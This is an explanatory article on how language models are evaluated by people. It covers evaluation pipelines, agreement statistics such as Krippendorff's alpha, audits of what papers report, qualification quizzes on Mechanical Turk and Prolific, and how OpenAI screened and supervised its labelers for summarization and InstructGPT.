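# Human evaluation of language models at scale: interfaces, evaluator selection, training, quality checks and payment

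## What a human evaluation pipeline is and where errors enter

Human evaluation of language models means having people judge what the models write. A company with a new model may pay people to compare its answers with those of the old one, and a research group may ask translators to mark the mistakes in machine translations. Researchers call these people annotators, raters, labelers or crowdworkers, and "evaluator" here means any of them. An item is one unit of work for an evaluator, such as a prompt with one or more model outputs. The pipeline is the series of steps from choosing the prompts to calculating the final score, and the organisers' decisions at each step can change the result.

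### Why people still judge the outputs

Language models can do this work too. A model judge is a language model prompted to score or rank other models' outputs, and it is cheaper and faster than a panel of people. Human evaluation is already the exception in some fields. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on a software platform for evaluating translations, reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

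One argument for keeping human evaluators is that model judges favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. This controls for the answer's quality, since all eight models ranked the same text. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other models did, and all eight showed the bias.

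A panel of judges from several developers reduces that bias, but not any biases the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with the length of the text, against 0.44 for human raters. Length is a reasonable sign of verbosity, so the higher correlation doesn't prove the model judges wrong, but the human raters were evidently responding to something else as well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a small study of human rights cases. Three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, yet each judge's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average. These correlations are probably low partly because the human annotators hardly agreed with one another, which makes their average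 noisy and limits how closely any judge can match it.

Model judges also need human checks. For languages with little training text, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends having people evaluate at least a small subset and recording which population they represent. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings as a substitute where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. Using human judgments in these ways does not establish how good they are.

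### Judging as measurement

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that judging data is a form of measurement and needs the same discipline. A team first defines the concept it cares about, such as the helpfulness of an answer. It then turns the definition into an instrument (a question, a scale, instructions), applies the instrument to the items, and checks the results for reliability, meaning that a repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity, meaning that the measurement captures the concept.

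The same paper distinguishes five sources of bad judgments. The five look alike in the data but need different fixes. In the examples below, a company wants to know whether its new model answers tenants' legal questions better than its old one. The item is a tenant's question about a withheld deposit, with one answer from each model.

| Source | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The evaluator picks the longer answer without reading either | Retrain or remove the evaluator |
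| Ambiguity | The instructions ask for the "better" answer and leave open whether accuracy or tone counts for more | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The tenant names no country, so nobody can tell which answer has the law right | Repair or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Evaluators differ over whether a blunt answer is rude | Refine the instructions or the scale |
| Identity | A chatbot makes the choice in the evaluator's place | Remove the evaluator |

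### One item from prompt to payment

The deposit question enters the pipeline when staff sample prompts. If they draw every prompt from one country, or from users who write unusually clear questions, the result applies only to those users. Preparing the text can also introduce errors. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had collected websites' terms of service for crowdworkers to rate for clarity. Removing the HTML code would have removed the bold type and font sizes that help a reader, but leaving it in risked making the text hard to read. Another interviewee's team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and had to choose between coding single sentences and whole exchanges. Coding whole exchanges raised agreement, but it meant that a remark repeated three times counted only once.

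Next, both models answer each prompt. They need the same instructions and length limit, or the evaluators will be comparing settings as well as models. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so one answer is weak evidence of how well it handles that prompt. Organisers therefore rely on having many prompts.

Recruiting determines whose judgments the evaluation relies on. The company can find evaluators through a crowdsourcing platform (a marketplace such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk) or a vendor, ask for volunteers, or recruit housing lawyers. A lawyer may notice that the friendlier answer cites a repealed rule, but a tenant can better judge whether tenants would understand it. Errors enter at this step when the evaluators are unrepresentative or lack the knowledge the task demands. All ten interviewees said that choosing evaluators was difficult, and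 seven said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly.

To prevent misunderstandings, candidates train on practice items and must pass a qualification quiz before they start paid work. Both the training and the quiz depend on the written guidelines. Longer guidelines settle more cases, but fewer people read them to the end. When many otherwise careful candidates miss the same quiz question, the cause is more likely to be the wording than the candidates.

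Evaluators then judge the outputs. Zouhar and Kocmi distinguish the protocol, which is the set of rules for what evaluators mark, on which scale and with which definitions, from the interface, which is the screen they use. For example, a team can implement the protocol "Score each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy" with a slider, a text box or a row of buttons. Two studies with the same protocol may therefore differ in what evaluators see and how long they take.

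A protocol can be pointwise or side-by-side. In pointwise evaluation, the evaluator judges one output at a time on an absolute scale. A harsh evaluator who happens to see more of the new model's answers drags down its score, so the assignment (the rule for who sees which item, and when) has to spread evaluators evenly over the models. Side-by-side evaluation puts two or more outputs for the same prompt on one screen, so one person's harshness affects all of them. But if the protocol asks only for a preference, one of two bad answers still wins. Order affects judgments in both designs, so organisers usually shuffle it. Inattention also causes errors. Harvey's interviewees attributed most evaluator errors to fatigue and to shortcuts such as scanning for keywords, and fewer to cheating.

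Hidden checks are meant to catch problems during judging. A honeypot item looks like any other but has a known answer. In the tenancy evaluation, it could be a pair of answers, one of which a lawyer has identified as misstating the deposit rule. An attention check tests only whether the evaluator is reading, for instance by including an instruction in the text to choose the left-hand answer. Someone who reads every word but knows nothing about tenancy law passes the attention check and may fail the honeypot. If the honeypots cover only the easy part of the task, evaluators can score well on them and do badly on the rest. Both kinds of check can miss fraud, such as one person working under several accounts or letting a chatbot do the judging.

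Aggregation turns several judgments of the deposit item into one result, by majority vote, by averaging, or by sending disputed items to an expert. This can hide genuine disagreement. Three of the ten interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but needed a single label for the next stage. Teams also discard judgments during aggregation, either every judgment of a bad item or every judgment by a bad evaluator. If they count evaluators as bad for often being in the minority, discarding those judgments makes agreement look higher than it was.

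Payment is the last step, but it affects all the earlier ones. Paying a fixed sum per item (a piece rate) rewards speed. Refusing to pay for rejected work can punish evaluators for a fault in the design. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all low agreement as evaluator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous instructions or impossible items, which would cause the same problem for new evaluators.

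### Agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Most teams assess quality by giving the same items to several evaluators and measuring inter-annotator agreement. The plain percentage of matching judgments misleads when one answer is much more common than the others, because evaluators who choose it nearly every time will match by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a coefficient that corrects for this:

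α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among evaluators who judged the same items. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same judgments were assigned to the items at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two evaluators each mark the same 100 answers as harmless or harmful:

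| | B: harmless | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmless** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **A: harmful** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two evaluators agree on 92 answers out of 100, so Dₒ is 0.08. Dₑ is the probability that two marks differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 marks, of which 190 are "harmless" and 10 are "harmful". That probability is 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or about 0.095. Alpha is then 1 − 0.08/0.095, roughly 0.16, so agreement of 92% is only slightly better than chance. The purpose was presumably to find harmful answers, but the evaluators agreed on only one of the nine that at least one of them marked as harmful.

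Alpha also works with more than two evaluators and with missing judgments, which helps because few people see every item in a large evaluation. On a numerical scale, it can weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Social scientists often require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, but Harvey and colleagues found no settled threshold for annotation work.

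Even a high alpha shows only that evaluators are consistent. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. The crowdworkers' alpha was about 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round of rating, but the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07). The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article and had no detectable link to the system that wrote the summary, so they were useless for ranking the systems, and no one could have known this from the agreement figures.

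The choice of human evaluators also affects how good a model judge appears. The largest judge that Narayanan tested correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, so it looks fairly sound or worthless depending on the comparison group. A stronger judge would probably not close the gap, because the experts' own scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better. It is unknown why the groups' scores diverged. The procedure differed as well as the people, because the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's earlier scores. The evidence also comes from a single dataset and does not establish that the experts were right.

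Asking the same evaluator to judge an item again some weeks later is a cheap further test. An evaluator who contradicts their earlier answer is being careless or guessing, while two who each repeat their own answers but disagree with each other probably have different standards. Teams rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers.

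### What published studies document

Readers can look for these errors only if a study describes its pipeline. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited how often studies in natural language processing (NLP) do so. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one journal for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They then used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to record 26 categories of information from the full papers for each annotation task, meaning one group of evaluators following one set of instructions on the same data. The audit covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

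To validate the extraction, at least two people filled in the same form for 41 other papers with 72 tasks and settled their differences. Gemini's agreement with the settled answers averaged an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.59 among the human coders. Gemini's alpha varied widely by question. It was 0.69 on whether a paper mentions evaluator training, but only 0.43 on whether it releases usable guidelines and 0.38 on how it recruited people. The human coders' answers also showed the paradox in the table above. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether papers state evaluators' nation of origin, but their alpha was −0.05 because hardly any paper does.

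Of the 2,667 tasks, 90.4% included information on who the evaluators were or where they came from. Far fewer included details relevant to the quality of the judgments: 34.1% had released guidelines, 24.0% had a statement of the evaluators' language proficiency, and 18.7% had any mention of training. Most of these rates have risen.

| Detail reported (% of tasks) | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
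| Source of evaluators | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| Total number of evaluators | 49.5 | 68.4 |
| Evaluators per item | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Released guidelines | 20.1 | 39.8 |
| Language proficiency | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| Training | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Specific rate of pay | 18.1 | 31.8 |
| Filtering of judgments afterwards | 28.1 | 23.9 |

Authors omit the number of evaluators per item, a basic fact, more often than they used to. It was missing for 31.1% of tasks before 2022 and 36.8% from 2022 on. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined rating experiments from one 2019 conference and found the number missing from 34% of them.

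Studies that evaluate models document less than studies that build datasets, and the gap persisted through all eight years. They more often omit details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that in some of these studies the authors judged the outputs themselves without saying so. That would matter a good deal, because authors usually know which output is theirs and benefit if it wins.

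The audit measures what papers report, so the 18.7% doesn't estimate how many evaluators receive training. A team may have trained its evaluators and left that out of the paper to save space. The search terms favoured papers that emphasised human judgment, so the rates probably make the field as a whole look somewhat better than it is. The sample also excludes companies' unpublished internal evaluations.

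## Qualification quizzes and training on Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was an online marketplace where companies and researchers paid workers to do small tasks. It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who relied on MTurk for a full-time income. Much of what researchers know about testing and training evaluators comes from studies on this platform.

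Amazon closed MTurk on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), and on the same day stopped offering MTurk workers through two of its other data-labelling services. A data worker and organiser told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Teams with lists of tested MTurk workers now have to recruit again elsewhere, but they can still use the same methods. Prolific, where two of the recent studies below found their evaluators, has similar filters, and researchers there write their own quizzes in much the same way.

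### Platform filters

Platform filters exclude people based on records the platform already holds. On MTurk, the usual filters were location, number of completed tasks, and approval rate, which is the share of those tasks that customers had accepted.

Some studies screened workers only by location and past approvals. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) let any US worker with more than 50 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95% rate how typical a sentence was, from 0 to 5. The rationale was that averaging many ratings of the same sentence produces a stable score. Averaging cancels random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most evaluators share, such as rewarding a fluent sentence that makes no sense.

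A high approval rate is also easy to get, because MTurk automatically approved any submission that the customer didn't reject within 30 days. The rate therefore mostly measures how rarely customers objected to a worker's submissions.

### Two warnings from 2021

Two studies published in 2021 gave researchers reason to doubt evaluators who had passed only these filters.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had MTurk workers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model for qualities such as coherence and grammar. The teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from the machine's, but the workers' ratings did not, despite strict platform filters. The workers did better when they saw a human story and a machine story together, so part of their trouble evidently came from the task's design,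 which had given them nothing to compare a story with.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested whether non-experts could tell stories, news articles and recipes written by people from those generated by GPT-3. Without training, evaluators did no better than chance (50%). The researchers then tried three kinds of short training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, gives a likely reason. MTurk evaluators tended to judge a text more by its form than its content, and the form of GPT-3's text was already good.

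Models have improved so much since then that spotting machine text is a poor test of an evaluator's skill. An evaluator who can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an answer can still notice that it gets the law wrong. The finding about training has held up better, because longer experience does seem to help where a few minutes of instruction did not. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recorded conversations and judged whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. Those least familiar with AI were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for those most familiar. This is only indirect evidence about reading, because the result is a correlation and a voice offers clues that text lacks.

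*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes how some researchers responded to the weakness of crowdworkers by switching to experts or to people they could train in person. Others kept using crowdworkers but tested them first. *TuringAdvice* (2020), which compared machine-written advice with advice from Reddit users, had already given MTurk workers a qualification exam and feedback on their work.

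### A two-step filter for summary evaluation

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023; a different group from the Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier) give the most detailed account of such testing in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They wanted a pool of MTurk workers who could evaluate article summaries consistently. Their platform filters were stricter than most, requiring a US location, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They admitted 200 people who met these conditions, in four rounds held at different times.

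The first step was a qualification task that included training. Candidates read definitions of six qualities of a good summary, such as being grammatical, being faithful to the article and covering its most important points, with good and bad examples of each. To show that they had read the instructions, they then had to restate them in their own words. In the quiz, they read three documents, each with one summary, and answered yes or no to whether it had each quality. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The last document also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

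Candidates who passed the attention check earned a "gold" rating if they made no mistakes in the quiz and "silver" if they made one. Both groups moved on to the second step, an endurance task of ten items. Each item had an article and four summaries, which candidates scored from 1 to 10 only on how well each captured the important points. The task took about an hour, and candidates who finished it passed, whatever scores they gave.

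| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Met the platform filters and took the quiz | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

The 62 people who failed the attention check, a single highlighted instruction, all had near-perfect approval records. The researchers rejected nobody's work, which was fair to the workers but left those records unchanged for later requesters. Removing these 62 people raised the average Krippendorff's alpha in the quiz from 0.25 to 0.41.

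A larger group of 112 people, 81% of those who passed the attention check, made more than one mistake. A count of the questions they missed would help show how far the quiz's wording, rather than the candidates, was to blame.

The task had ten items because Zhang and colleagues found that they needed at least eight from each worker to distinguish the workers' agreement from random noise. The 12 workers who finished had an alpha of 0.396 (0.443 for the gold group and 0.358 for the silver group). Three researchers in the field did the same task for comparison and agreed with one another less. Their best pair reached 0.268 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two people, compared with 0.55 for the best pair of workers. Competent readers differ on how important a point is, so the researchers' lower agreement doesn't make them worse judges.

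One of the 12 workers who finished was probably careless. This worker agreed with the others much less than they agreed among themselves, and submitted most items in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute. That is a slow pace for silent reading, so the timing alone would be weak evidence, but together with the low agreement it is fairly persuasive. Excluding this worker raised the group's alpha to 0.454.

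The two steps cost $514 in wages and platform fees, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. The cost was low partly because the quiz paid $1, or $2 an hour by the researchers' own figures.

### Comparison with other filters

To see whether the filter helped with new work, Zhang and colleagues gave the 12 workers a different task. Each of its 30 items contained a reference summary and four other summaries. For each of the four, workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of its information appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's information appeared in it. Eight of the 12 workers finished within a week. The researchers gave the same task to 276 workers who had not taken the quiz, and to workers from CloudResearch, a company that maintains its own pool of tested participants.

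They also tried to improve the untested workers' ratings afterwards with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings and removes workers whose estimated competence is below a chosen threshold.

| Method | People at the start | Kept | Evaluators per item | Items covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quiz | 276 | all | 20 | 30 of 30 | 0.080 |
| MACE, threshold 0.5 | 276 | 19.2% | 2.4 | 30 of 30 | 0.380 |
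| MACE, threshold 0.7 | 276 | 7.6% | 1.2 | 18 of 30 | 0.754 |
| CloudResearch | 45 | 8 people | 8 | 30 of 30 | 0.513 |
| Two-step filter | 200 | 8 people | 8 | 30 of 30 | 0.534 |

The untested workers agreed with one another barely more than chance. Dividing them into groups of five and using each group's median score raised alpha only to 0.188, which suggests that combining scores is not a substitute for testing workers. Keeping only workers who had spent long enough reading and had finished at least three items made almost no difference.

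The high alpha for MACE at the stricter threshold is misleading because it covers only 18 items, with barely more than one evaluator each. MACE also favours people who agree with others, so higher agreement among the people it keeps is partly a result of how it selects them.

The gap between 0.080 and 0.534 is large, but selection may not explain all of it. The successful workers had also studied the training material and scored 40 summaries before the final task. A group with the same practice but no screening would have shown how much of the gap came from learning.

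Zhang and colleagues report that the final task cost $27 per worker with their filter, $31 through CloudResearch and $175 with MACE. The $27 seems to leave out recruitment, since eight workers at that price cost $216 and recruitment cost $514. Recruitment adds about $64 for each of the eight workers who finished, so the filtered pool cost more than CloudResearch for a single task of this size and would have become cheaper only through repeated use.

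### Agreement without correctness

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the workers who passed both steps were right as well as consistent by comparing their answers to a random sample of 50 questions with the median judgment of experts. The correlation was 0.03 for these workers, 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers and 0.10 for the workers retained using MACE. The confidence intervals are very wide (−0.61 to 0.65 for the two-step filter), so the true correlation could be substantial. Still, the study offers no evidence that the workers who passed were right, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correctness.

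This resembles the SummEval result in the previous section, where crowdworkers agreed with one another but not with experts. Here the two-step workers' scores correlated significantly with those of the separately recruited CloudResearch workers. Both groups were apparently responding to real properties of the summaries, though perhaps not the ones the experts had in mind. The experts, with an alpha of 0.52, agreed with one another no more than the workers did. But three OpenAI models available in 2023 correlated with the expert judgment at 0.73 to 0.83, so the experts' judgment was at least predictable from the texts.

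A plausible explanation is that neither step tested the skill the final task required. In the quiz, workers gave yes-or-no answers on six qualities, and the endurance task rewarded them for finishing. In the final task, they judged how much information two summaries shared. Zhang and colleagues advise starting with the real task and then working out what training and tests it requires.

### Quizzes and training in 2025 and 2026

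Three recent studies used platform filters as the first step in preparing their evaluators, and their thresholds show little consensus on where to set such filters. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had people mark errors in texts that models had written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had people check summaries of novels. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026), a doctoral thesis, collected ratings of chatbots that make recommendations.

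| Study | Platform | Approval rate | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | MTurk | at least 90% | at least 500 |
| Kasner and colleagues | Prolific | over 99% | over 100 |
| Joko | Prolific | 100% | at least 1,000 |

The fourth study, by Li and colleagues, used no crowdsourcing platform for its detailed ratings and recruited graduate students instead.

Joko's evaluators rated conversations on seven aspects, such as relevance and whether the chatbot tried to spark interest in something new. The interface required them to pass a quiz on what the aspects meant before they could start. The study also excluded people who did badly on hidden test items. Alpha averaged 0.436 over the seven aspects, compared with 0.327 for the same aspects in an earlier dataset. It was highest for relevance (0.612) and lowest for sparking interest (0.226), the only aspect for which alpha was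 slightly higher in the earlier dataset. Evaluators who learn the same definition of "interest" from a quiz can still differ in what they find interesting. The comparison between the datasets is only rough, because the earlier one contained conversations between people, while Joko's came from nine chatbots of very different quality, and alpha tends to be higher when items differ greatly.

Kasner and colleagues gave candidates a detailed tutorial, then a quiz that asked them to mark errors in five texts using six categories, such as "contradictory" and "misleading". They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the candidate's marks that matched the researchers' marks with the share of the researchers' marks that the candidate found. A score of 1 means identical marks. Candidates needed more than 0.5, and 50 of 230 passed. Pay for the quiz averaged £9.58 an hour, whether or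 not candidates passed.

The researchers later reviewed a sample of 108 errors that the successful candidates had marked in the main task. They judged 49 of the marks (45%) correct, 4 partly correct and 31 wrong. In another 17 cases the evaluator had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and the researchers couldn't decide about the remaining 7. By the same method, they judged 49.5% of the marks made by language models correct, so the evaluators were about as accurate as the models, even though they had outperformed nearly four-fifths of the candidates.

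Deng and colleagues gave MTurk workers an English comprehension test with the same two activities as the real work. In both, workers decided whether a summary contained a particular fact and whether a sentence in the summary was true to the book. Majority votes of three workers matched expert labels 86.8% of the time on the first activity and 67.8% on the second, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched them 98.1% and 91.6% of the time. The workers probably did worse on the second activity because it required more reading. They could find a fact in a summary in moments, but to check a sentence they had to search an excerpt of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Workers may read an excerpt that long carefully to pass a test, but less carefully after many repetitions.

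Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students in AI rate recorded conversations on 18 aspects of human-like speech, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). Before the paid work, the students read detailed guidelines and completed several trial batches of five recordings, at 20 to 30 minutes a batch, so that everyone would apply the scale the same way. Three experts then reviewed all the ratings and changed 29.44% of them, by about two points on average.

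The experts made many corrections despite such careful preparation, but some may reflect their knowledge of whether each speaker was a person or a machine, which the evaluators didn't have. An expert who knows that a voice is artificial may hear its rhythm as more mechanical. A classifier trained on the revised ratings distinguished people from machines more accurately, which Li and colleagues take as confirmation of the experts' changes. But the classifier would also have improved if the experts had let this knowledge guide their ratings.

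### Building a quiz

Untested workers did so poorly in Zhang and colleagues' final task that there is a strong case for testing evaluators. The evidence for any particular kind of training is weak, because none of these studies compared trained and untrained evaluators on the same quality ratings. What follows is therefore partly inference from the evidence.

Quiz items should require the same judgment as the real work, on texts of the same length. In the tenancy evaluation from the previous section, a useful item would pair a friendly answer that gives the wrong deadline for returning a deposit with a dry one that gives the right deadline. A multiple-choice question about the meaning of "accuracy" would be easier to write, but it tests only whether candidates have read the definition. It works best as a first screening step, as in Joko's study. Some items should also come late in a long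 session, because people tire.

Borderline cases belong in the training, such as a pair in which one answer is correct but leaves out an exception and the other is complete but hard to follow. Evaluators will meet many such pairs, and if one answer is better under the guidelines, candidates need to see that preference applied and explained. If the guidelines don't clearly settle the choice, the pair makes a poor scored question because a careful candidate could defend either answer.

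A quiz also trains candidates if it tells them which questions they got wrong and which rule in the guidelines applies. They can then correct a misreading before it affects hundreds of items. But workers share the correct answers with each other, so a team that gives feedback needs a stock of fresh questions.

The pass mark involves a trade-off that is easy to calculate. Imagine a quiz of 18 yes-or-no questions that allows one mistake. If a candidate has the same chance of matching the answer key on every question, the probability of passing is:

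P(pass) = p¹⁸ + 18 × (1 − p) × p¹⁷

p is the chance of matching the key on one question. The first term is the probability of no mistakes, and the second is the probability of exactly one.

| Chance of matching the key per question | Passes at the first attempt | Passes within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

The strict pass mark excludes nearly all the weak candidates, but also more than half of those who would match the answer key nine times out of ten. A second attempt with new questions recovers many of them and admits few of the weakest. A retake with the same questions would mostly measure memory. A longer quiz also separates the groups better, but takes more paid time.

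### Selecting people who think like the author

The calculation assumes that the answer key is correct, but in most of these studies the key reflects the researchers' opinions, so workers pass by agreeing with the researchers. OpenAI also used agreement with its researchers' labels to screen its early contractors.

Such an answer key can be unreliable. When all seven of Kasner and colleagues' annotators marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement with one another was an F1 of 0.444. To pass the quiz, candidates needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' marks on five of those texts. Some of the researchers might well have failed, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the five texts may have been clearer than the rest.

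How much this matters depends on the question. If the quiz asks whether an answer states the deposit rule correctly, a lawyer can determine the correct answer, and people who disagree are wrong. If it asks whether a blunt answer is rude, the quiz removes people with a different sense of politeness. The remaining evaluators will agree with one another more, and a reader who sees only their alpha will think the question is more settled than it is.

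Teams can reduce the danger by having several people answer the quiz independently before anyone sees a key, and scoring only the questions on which they agree. They can also measure how the quiz affects the results by having some of the candidates who paid attention but failed judge a sample of the real items, then comparing their verdicts with those of the people who passed. If the two groups prefer different models, the choice of quiz has decided the outcome, and only an independent check of the answers can show which group was right.

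## OpenAI's contractors, from forty labelers to Project Lily

For its early work on training models with human judgments, OpenAI hired and trained its own contractors, whom it called labelers, instead of using Mechanical Turk. Two papers describe how it chose and supervised them. In September 2026, 404 Media reported on a much larger group of contractors who read and rate real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily.

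OpenAI used the early contractors' judgments both to train its models and to evaluate them. In the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the original model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If evaluators misunderstand what the researchers want, the misunderstanding can therefore affect the model's behaviour.

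### The summarization project of 2020

In an earlier project, evaluators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to prevent this from happening again when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first compared many pairs of summaries themselves, then hired a few evaluators, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group.

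OpenAI recruited that group through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so labelers didn't earn more by rushing.

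In the main task, evaluators read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded how confident they were in their choice. Most comparisons went to only one evaluator each, but 10% to 20% of each evaluator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show evaluators where they differed from others. Evaluators could raise hard cases in a shared chat room, at office hours and occasionally in one-on-one video calls. OpenAI fired the lowest performers.

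On a subset of pairs the researchers also judged, evaluators chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so evaluators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs and rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed.

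Stiennon and colleagues also looked for drift, a gradual change in the evaluators' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by Reddit users, so a change in how often evaluators preferred the model's summaries could have indicated drift. The rate stayed roughly constant.

The reward model became no more accurate when the researchers left out data from evaluators with poorer agreement. Those evaluators had already passed the training, however, so this result is only weak evidence about the value of testing candidates. Taking the most common answer from three evaluators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team still usually collected one judgment per pair because it preferred to cover more pairs.

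### Screening for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. They trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. Evaluators now had to judge stories, brainstorming, answers to questions and many other kinds of output, and some prompts were about controversial or sensitive subjects. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using four screening criteria.

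| Criterion | What candidates did | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive speech | Marked prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Ranking | Ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Writing | Wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average of 6 out of 7 from researchers |
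| Self-assessment | Named topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | None |

Agreement with the researchers is a reasonable standard for flagging sensitive content, since the company has to decide what it counts as sensitive. The 75% cutoff is demanding for ranking, given that the researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though the tasks differ.

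The writing test required candidates to produce a good response, which is harder than recognising one. It also tested a skill the job required, because contractors wrote the example responses the model first learned from.

OpenAI intended the self-assessment to help it build a team that could together recognise offensive content about many groups. It could not legally hire people by demographic characteristics, so it asked candidates what they felt able to judge. An overconfident candidate would do well on this question. The researchers selected the final team subjectively from anonymised results, using the cutoffs as guides.

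### Instructions and daily contact

The contractors went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to make this contact easier.

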